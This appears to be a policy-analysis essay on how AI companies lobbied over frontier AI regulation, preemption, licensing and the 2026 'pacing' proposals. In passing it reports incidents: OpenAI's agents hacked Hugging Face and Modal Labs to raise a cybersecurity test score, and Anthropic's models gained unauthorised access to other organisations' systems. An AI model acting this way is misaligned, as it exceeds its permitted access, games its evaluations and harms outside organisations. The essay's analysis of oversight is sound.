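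OpenAI calls its route to a national law "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws on frontier safety and Congress then adopts them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that OpenAI's plan would then preempt the states. In September OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including two on safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, while calling for mandatory national rules (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

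Lehane's argument partly undermines the case for preemption. If states can create a "de facto national standard" by copying one another, a federal law is less necessary to end the patchwork of state laws. It would mainly be needed to stop states from later adding requirements to the standard, which he calls "policy creep".

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have preempted state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill's federal duties were weaker than the FRONTIER Act's.

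Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but would not have needed a licence. A laboratory could have paid them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the verifiers, although developers would still choose and hire them.

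The draft would also have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and barred every other agency from blocking models. Court review would protect developers from a government that wanted to block a model for political reasons, but the FRONTIER Act also lets a developer go to court after an initial hearing. The practical difference is that the draft would leave the model in use during the court case, which matters a great deal if the danger is imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under current law, and concluded that business interests had won out.

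Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The first draft is good evidence of the deal Anthropic was willing to propose in private, but weaker evidence of its final position. In November, Amodei publicly proposed giving the government power to block risky training.

The basic trade was the same as in June 2025, when he offered to let a federal standard supersede state laws. At that time the alternative to a federal disclosure rule was a moratorium, and the rule was an improvement on it. By October 2026 the alternative was the FRONTIER Act.

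### CCIA's $600 billion

The associations' best-known argument for a single federal law is a November 2025 estimate by Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of the estimated saving, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax.

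The estimate of $561 billion in extra federal revenue depends on how much state laws slow AI adoption and how much productivity would rise with faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast reports that both assumptions are CCIA's own. Federal taxes take roughly 17 or 18 cents of each dollar of national income, so the estimate implies about $3.2 trillion in extra output over the decade, or close to 1% of the economy every year.

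State AI laws would have to be very burdensome to cost that much. When CCIA published the figure, Colorado's general law on automated decisions had not taken effect, and SB 53 covered only a handful of laboratories. Future laws could cost more, but an estimate that includes them depends on predicting what legislatures will do.

The number also cannot be used to support the FRONTIER Act, because Wagener's estimate was for preempting state AI laws in general, while Section 9(b) would displace only rules on catastrophic risk. The estimate covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out the benefits of the state laws themselves, such as a job for an applicant whom a biased tool would have rejected.

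### What the bargain offers

Most proposals in Washington differed from the bargain people often describe, which is narrow federal duties in return for the end of broad state laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Most laws on AI, broad and narrow | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Disclosure, incident reports, outside verification |
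| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, with no end date | The same areas, with daily fines and a power to suspend models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | As in July, but stricter state laws survive | Full text not yet published |

As sponsors proposed stronger federal duties, they proposed to displace fewer state laws. Only the moratorium would have ended broad state laws, and it would have put nothing in their place. The FRONTIER Act would replace three narrow state laws with a narrow federal one. That would help OpenAI, which must deal with the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would do little for a firm that sells hiring software in Colorado, or for CCIA, which had asked Connecticut's governor to veto a bill with rules on hiring tools. This probably best explains the associations' lack of enthusiasm.

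Opponents of preemption also dislike the timing. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, said the July bill would block state laws immediately, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Carson also feared that courts would apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers, and objected that preemption would be permanent.

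On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption, so state laws that are more protective than the federal one would survive. This wouldn't change much at first, because the July bill was already stricter than SB 53 in most respects. But companies also want preemption to protect them from laws that states have yet to write, and a floor wouldn't protect them from stricter ones. If New York later shortened its reporting deadline to 24 hours, a laboratory would have to meet it.

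The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that the country needs one standard. Obernolte said in July that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A federal law that sets only a minimum and lets states go further would mostly abandon that aim, although states may have less reason to legislate once a strong federal law exists.

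The House had not voted on the bill by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the bill was referred to committee in July, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will have the House majority in the next Congress, which should favour a federal floor that states could exceed.

Senate negotiators are working on a different text. Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty of care for developers, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). SB 1047 also contained a duty of care, so companies' response to the Senate text will be a good measure of how much regulation they would accept in exchange for preemption.

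### Election money

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The fund wants a national framework in place of differing state laws, and in November 2025 its advocacy arm began a $10 million campaign to press Congress for one. OpenAI does not run the fund, and during a 2026 visit to Congress, Altman distanced himself from the campaign spending.

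In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger protections. Carson, one of the main critics of the FRONTIER Act's preemption, helps lead both Public First Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bill would regulate Anthropic, but Carson's objections to it went further than Anthropic's own draft, which suggests that the money did not dictate them.

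By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to committees supporting AI-friendly candidates for state office. It would have had less reason to do so if it expected Congress to take AI regulation away from the states soon.

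## Why have laboratory leaders asked for stricter rules on the most powerful models?

Anthropic's leaked bill of October 2026 would have required the government to go to court before blocking a model. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let an agency stop a laboratory from training a model. He was reviving a request that OpenAI and Microsoft had made in 2023 and later dropped.

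### The licence of 2023

The idea of licensed oversight for AI is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to enforce it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete for customers. Clark and Hadfield thought governments were too slow and knew too little to regulate AI directly. The weakness is that companies may choose lenient regulators, so the government has to monitor the regulators and revoke the licences of bad ones. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers follow much the same design. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, whose leaked bill had private evaluators but no licences.

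In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself, and audits by outside experts. He said computing power was the easiest way to set the threshold, but a list of dangerous abilities would be more accurate. He wanted to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside him, asked senators to regulate uses of AI instead. IBM took the same position in Brazil two years later.

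Microsoft went further on 25 May with its blueprint *Governing AI*, which proposed licences for the most capable models and also for the data centres that run them. Developers would have to notify the government before large training runs and let outside experts test the results. Microsoft owns such data centres and could have met these conditions more easily than most rivals. Two months earlier, it had told the European Commission to regulate the risk of applications and not the technology. The EU was close to adopting a binding law, while Congress had no bill, so Microsoft risked little by asking for a licence in Washington.

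*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose two dozen authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave the best argument for such rules. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is released, and that copies can spread through theft or open release. If that is right, some duties have to apply before release, which rules on how models are used can't achieve. The paper recommended safety standards, a register so that regulators know what companies are building, and enforcement powers that might include licences.

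### Promises in place of a licence

The arrangements made that summer were all voluntary. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test models before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, guard the models against theft and publish their limitations. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September, according to a White House fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Signing was easy for these eight because few of them were trying to build the world's strongest language model.

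On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, agree on good practice and share information with governments. The forum, which Amazon and Meta joined the following year, can't punish its members.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the United States came to a binding rule. It required developers to share safety test results with the government once a training run passed 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

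### Why support for licensing faded

Trump's election can't be the whole explanation, because the companies' support for strict rules had weakened before it. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no licence, although the company could still say that it wanted federal rules. By March 2025 it was proposing voluntary federal review. That May, Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI, according to the Washington Post.

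In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that at the peak of concern about AI risk in 2023–2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to ..." and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. A backlash did follow, but the most concrete demand for a licence had come from Altman and Microsoft, who were not fringe voices.

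Competition probably mattered more. When Altman testified in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the strongest model available. By early 2025, several American laboratories had caught up, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good that anyone could download. An American licensing requirement would have slowed OpenAI but not DeepSeek. The catastrophes that licensing was meant to prevent hadn't happened, so dropping the proposal did OpenAI little political harm.

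### What changed in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic moved back towards mandatory rules in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint proposed preempting state laws and making the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring "recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI again.

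On 10 June Amodei called for compulsory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought more aggressive rules might become necessary. Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also asked for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator per developer.

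On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Its agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to try to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to adapt. The disclosure came after the June proposals, so it can't explain them, but it made them much easier to defend.

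A week later, employees of the frontier laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. Amodei was one of them. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

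OpenAI, as a company, cautiously endorsed the open letter from frontier lab employees. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

### The September call

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, a position he had previously taken only conditionally. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

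He proposed three steps. Laboratories would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement on AI safety with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The investment writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips used in training runs, did not. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.

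### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September the president and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
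- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It acknowledges that governments might eventually write the measures into law.

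Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while the White House AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg took a view closer to Amodei's, saying the Accord was not "the only thing that we will ever do" but something the whole industry could agree to (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*).

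Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling what they should check. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, called the arrangement a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter ones.

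### Amodei's November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, not only before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. These rules would cover the testing stage, when the 2026 breaches happened.

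Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. An agency could then block a release or an internal training run. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions, but the plan no longer includes the court order that Anthropic's October draft required.

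The evaluators inside the laboratories would work like bank examiners, who have desks in the banks they supervise. They would check whether a company does what its safety documents promise, which readers can't tell from the documents alone.

The fourth principle is a "speed limit". After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. If a laboratory produced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each new model out of capabilities research for about half of that time, though researchers could go on using the previous model. The rule would need to define "significantly more capable" carefully, because a company could otherwise avoid the wait by taking many small steps.

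Finally, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. In a second article, Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap on computing would also have directly reduced Nvidia's sales.

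Parekh fairly describes the testing power and the thresholds together as close to "a license to train". An agency could stop a model without showing that disaster was imminent, which the FRONTIER Act's suspension power does require. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have worked similarly.

Amodei also changed his position on preemption. He now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. His change came eleven days after the FRONTIER Act's sponsors made theirs and a few weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, so he may have been responding to the political shift. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness, restoring liability that Anthropic had left out of its requests on SB 53.

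### What the laboratories did without a law

Anthropic announced several steps of its own on the same day. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that this period could get longer. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its software for detecting misuse. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

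Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants Congress to impose. Competition could explain the difference, because a laboratory that waits falls behind its rivals unless a rule makes them wait too. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, after the game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. This is probably the best single explanation of why a company would ask for a law against something it could stop doing on its own.

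Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on shared limits and to prove their safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. However, Parekh notes that the essay gives government no role and includes no waiting period or means of enforcement.

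### "Regulatory capture"

Sacks had written in the spring that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". In December, Axios reported that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that served its own interests. Amodei had already addressed this accusation in September, writing that his company had always argued for well-considered regulation even when people accused it of capture, hype or "doomerism".

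The plan would cover only companies near the frontier, so small start-ups would have no direct duties, and Anthropic would be among the first companies that an agency could stop. That counts against the accusation, but Anthropic also helped design the rules, and its critics on the left dislike that as much as Sacks does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but, like Sacks, doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

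### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's laboratory. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and paying customers lose something if a chatbot's maker agrees to improve it more slowly.

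Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about evaluations and staffing, which each company can decide for itself. A joint slowdown carries more antitrust risk. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

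The risk of such suits is another reason to want a statute. If Congress imposes a waiting period, companies that observe it are obeying the law and don't need to agree with one another. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even when the regulation would help them. That protection may not cover everything the leaders have said to one another in public.

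### Open-weight developers

Days before the employees' letter, nearly every major technology company signed a separate letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, the company replied that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). Amodei repeated his warnings about authoritarian governments and about people using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", the training of one model on another's output.

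The denial is accurate, but open-weight developers still have reason to worry. The November plan would require a model above a threshold to have safeguards that match its abilities. Since users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, an agency might find that no open model above the threshold could qualify, which would effectively ban such models even though nobody had proposed a ban. That would be the correct result for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for one whose main danger is moderately better hacking, since defenders use open models too.

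### Too weak?

Other critics think the laboratories want too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the leading company should set the pace. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he criticized the comparison with bank examiners, arguing that examiners have influence because the government can punish a bank, while METR, the research group that was to monitor Anthropic, could not punish anyone. This was a good objection to the September plan. The November version partly answers it by giving an agency the power to block training, which would support the evaluators' work, but only if Congress passes the law.

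The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the federal floor and the liability rule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects to Anthropic's older strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", of leading the field so that rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and doesn't think spreading them justifies the faster development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports his worry. Anthropic's waiting period and training delay came later that month.

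In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on OpenAI's essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a laboratory that had to prove its safeguards before each step could fail to do so. But OpenAI gives no number for its "evolving limits" and doesn't say who would judge the proof.

### 2023 and 2026 compared

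| Proposal | Who would check | Who could stop a model | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, May 2023 | A new agency and outside auditors | The agency, by taking away the licence | Law |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | A new agency, with internal and external testers | The agency, through licences for models and data centres | Law |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The companies, with some outside testing | Only the company | Voluntary |
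| White House Accord, September 2026 | An internal team, an outside auditor and the board | Only the company | Voluntary |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the laboratory | An agency, even during training | Law |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Shared standards |

In both years the White House answered requests for binding rules with a voluntary agreement, but by 2026 the evidence of danger had changed a great deal. In 2023 Altman was describing what future models might do. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's incidents. Amodei pointed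 out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the automation of AI research was already under way, with AI writing most of the code at the major laboratories.

The loudest request still came from a company that was ahead of its rivals. OpenAI was ahead when Altman asked for a licensing requirement. Anthropic was ahead in September 2026, with two profitable quarters in a row, and Basu reports that it was telling investors how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. A market leader has an interest in rules that make it harder for competitors to catch up.

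The idea that leading companies want rules to protect their position fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which asked for stronger rules than its rivals wanted in 2024, when it was well behind OpenAI commercially. Capability thresholds are also an odd way for a leader to protect its position, because the leading company reaches each threshold first and has to wait while the others catch up. Anthropic would gain if it could also prove that its safeguards work faster than anyone else could, and it may well expect to.

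The companies also had far more money at stake in 2026. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Altman said that it would delay its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic floated in November, and Karpf had held the planned flotation against Amodei two months earlier. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay to its next model, so investors did not seem to think that waiting would cost the company much.

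## When do firms prefer frontier-only rules, and when risk tiers?

In November 2026, Amodei asked for a law that could stop his own company from training a model. Four years earlier, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking the EU to regulate the uses of AI and to keep general-purpose models out of its high-risk rules. The table shows where nine companies and associations stood on the main proposals, and when. "Conditional" means a company supported only part of a proposal or wanted a changed version. "Silent" means it took no public position in its own name, and a dash means its position is unclear or unknown.

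| | Model duties in the EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Rules on high-risk uses | Federal preemption | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Opposed, 2022; conditional, June 2023 | Opposed, Aug 2024 | Silent, 2025; wanted it stricter, Aug 2026 | Conditional, 2022 | Support, March 2025 | Conditional, Sept 2026 |
| Anthropic | – | Conditional, July–Aug 2024 | Support, Sept 2025 | – | Opposed the moratorium, June 2025 | Silent; weaker draft of its own, Oct 2026 |
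| Google | Opposed, 2022–23 | Opposed, 2024 | Silent, 2025 | Conditional, 2022–24 | Support, 2025 | Silent, 2026 |
| Microsoft | Opposed, 2022; conditional, Oct 2023 | – | Silent, 2025 | Conditional, 2023–24 | Support, June 2025 | Silent, 2026 |
| Meta | Opposed, 2022–23 | Opposed, 2024 | Silent, 2025 | Conditional, Feb 2024 | Support, 2025 | Silent, 2026 |
| xAI | – | Support (Musk), Aug 2024 | Silent, 2025 | Opposed in Colorado, 2026 | Silent, 2025 | – |
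| BSA | Opposed, 2022–23 | – | Opposed, 2025 | Conditional, 2021–23 | – | – |
| CCIA | Opposed, 2023 | Opposed, Sept 2024 | Oppose unless amended, 2025 | Conditional, 2023; opposed in Connecticut, 2026 | Support, 2025 | Silent, 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | Opposed, Aug 2024 | Objected to state bills like it, Sept 2025 | Conditional, March 2025 | Conditional, March 2025 | – |

A company that stays silent on a bill while its trade associations fight it probably doesn't want the bill, though it may not mind it much. GovTech names Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents of SB 53, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records "no public stance" for both. For OpenAI, at least, these describe the same conduct. It signalled opposition to the rules California was pursuing without naming the bill, according to Gizmodo's *California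 Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*. The same article notes that two associations opposing SB 53 have members like Amazon, Google and Meta. In New York, according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed the RAISE Act through three groups, one of them CCIA.

### What the same paperwork costs three companies

Cost is the most obvious possible explanation. In an example with invented figures, complying with an AI law costs every company $1 million a year in staff, documents and lawyers. A laboratory with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a software vendor with $50 million and a start-up with $2 million all sell hiring tools. The laboratory and the start-up have also each trained a frontier model, the start-up with its investors' money.

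| Kind of rule | Laboratory | Vendor | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier-only, any revenue | 0.01% of revenue | Nothing | 50% |
| Frontier-only, above $500 million in revenue | 0.01% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Risk tiers, any revenue | 0.01% | 2% | 50% |
| Risk tiers, above $500 million in revenue | 0.01% | Nothing | Nothing |

The vendor should prefer frontier-only rules, which never reach it. The start-up should care much more about the revenue threshold than about the kind of rule. For the laboratory, the paperwork is a rounding error in every row, so paperwork can't be why it lobbies for one kind of rule over the other. (Real costs aren't quite fixed, since a large company has more products to document, but they probably grow much more slowly than revenue.)

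The table leaves out the costs that could matter to the laboratory. For a $500 million training run, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $50 million, equal to 0.5% of this laboratory's revenue and fifty times the cost of the paperwork. Damages for a catastrophe, which the bill counted from $500 million, would have started at 5% of revenue.

The leading laboratories have publicly supported exemptions for smaller developers. A laboratory that mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals would instead ask for risk tiers with no revenue threshold. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI urged California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies can bear more easily (Lehane, 2025). Anthropic cited the exemption for smaller companies as one of SB 53's merits when it published its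 compliance framework.

### Rules that fall on someone else

Perhaps companies simply favour rules that bind others. If so, AI laboratories and the firms that use their models should each want the duties to fall on the other.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turned this conflict into a game and worked out what each side would do. One player is a generalist, such as a laboratory that builds a general-purpose model. The other is a specialist that adapts the model for a particular job, such as hiring. The moves come in this order:

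1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model up to some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises the product to a final level of safety, or walks away.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist's level is *a*, the final level is *s*, and the companies split revenue evenly, the generalist earns *s*/2 − *a*² and the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *a*)². The results below all assume an even split.

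| | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each company stops at a safety level of 0.25.

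Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, just below the 0.50 the product reached without a rule. The rule makes the product slightly less safe because it changes what happens if the generalist does nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the generalist would have lost half its revenue. Under the rule, the specialist has to do all the work up to 0.49 or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a tiny profit. So the generalist stops spending on safety, keeps almost all its revenue and earns more than before.

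In the paper's own version of this case, the companies also take the rule into account when they bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. Final safety is again 0.49.

Only weak rules backfire like this, because a minimum above 0.50 can't leave the product less safe than it was. A minimum that is too strict would drive the specialist out, however. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple game, when the rule applies only to the specialist, there is always some weak minimum that backfires, unless one company takes all the revenue.

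Both companies gain when the rule binds them both at the right level. With safety minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, each spends more and earns more. A promise couldn't achieve this, because once the generalist had built to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised (a profit of 0.3125 against 0.25). The generalist would be left with 0.125, less than it makes with no deal, so it wouldn't build to 0.5 in the first place. A law makes both promises believable, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation. The paper also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and both effects appeared again.

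The game fits the events of 2022 quite well. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the EU to place duties on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose, the kind of rule that benefits the generalist in the game. The European Digital SME Alliance objected that this would leave small firms with the compliance work.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. The game assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that a specialist can make up for any safety the generalist left out. A hiring-tool vendor can partly do this by testing for bias, but it can't do much about a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. The game is therefore of little use for analyzing the harms that frontier-only rules target.

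This kind of self-interest also clearly fails to explain some lobbying. Anthropic backed SB 53, which applies to Anthropic, and Musk backed SB 1047 while xAI was planning to train models that the bill would have covered. BSA represents many firms that fit the game's specialist role, yet it opposed duties on the generalists in Europe. And if companies only wanted to push duties onto their customers, the laboratories should have kept resisting model rules after 2022, but most of them signed the EU's Code of Practice.

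### Rules that describe what companies already do

A better explanation of the change is that the laboratories had begun publishing frontier safety frameworks in 2023, so a law requiring such a framework in 2025 added little to their burden. Anthropic noted in its response to the draft report of Newsom's working group that many of the recommendations matched practices it and other laboratories already followed. In 2022, by contrast, the EU was proposing to make model developers manage the risks of an "intended purpose" that their models didn't have.

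The same explanation applies to some smaller puzzles. In a 2022 white paper, OpenAI asked for an exemption that depended on precautions it said it was already taking. In June 2026, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it asked Congress to build on what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common. A company already subject to all three would have little new to do.

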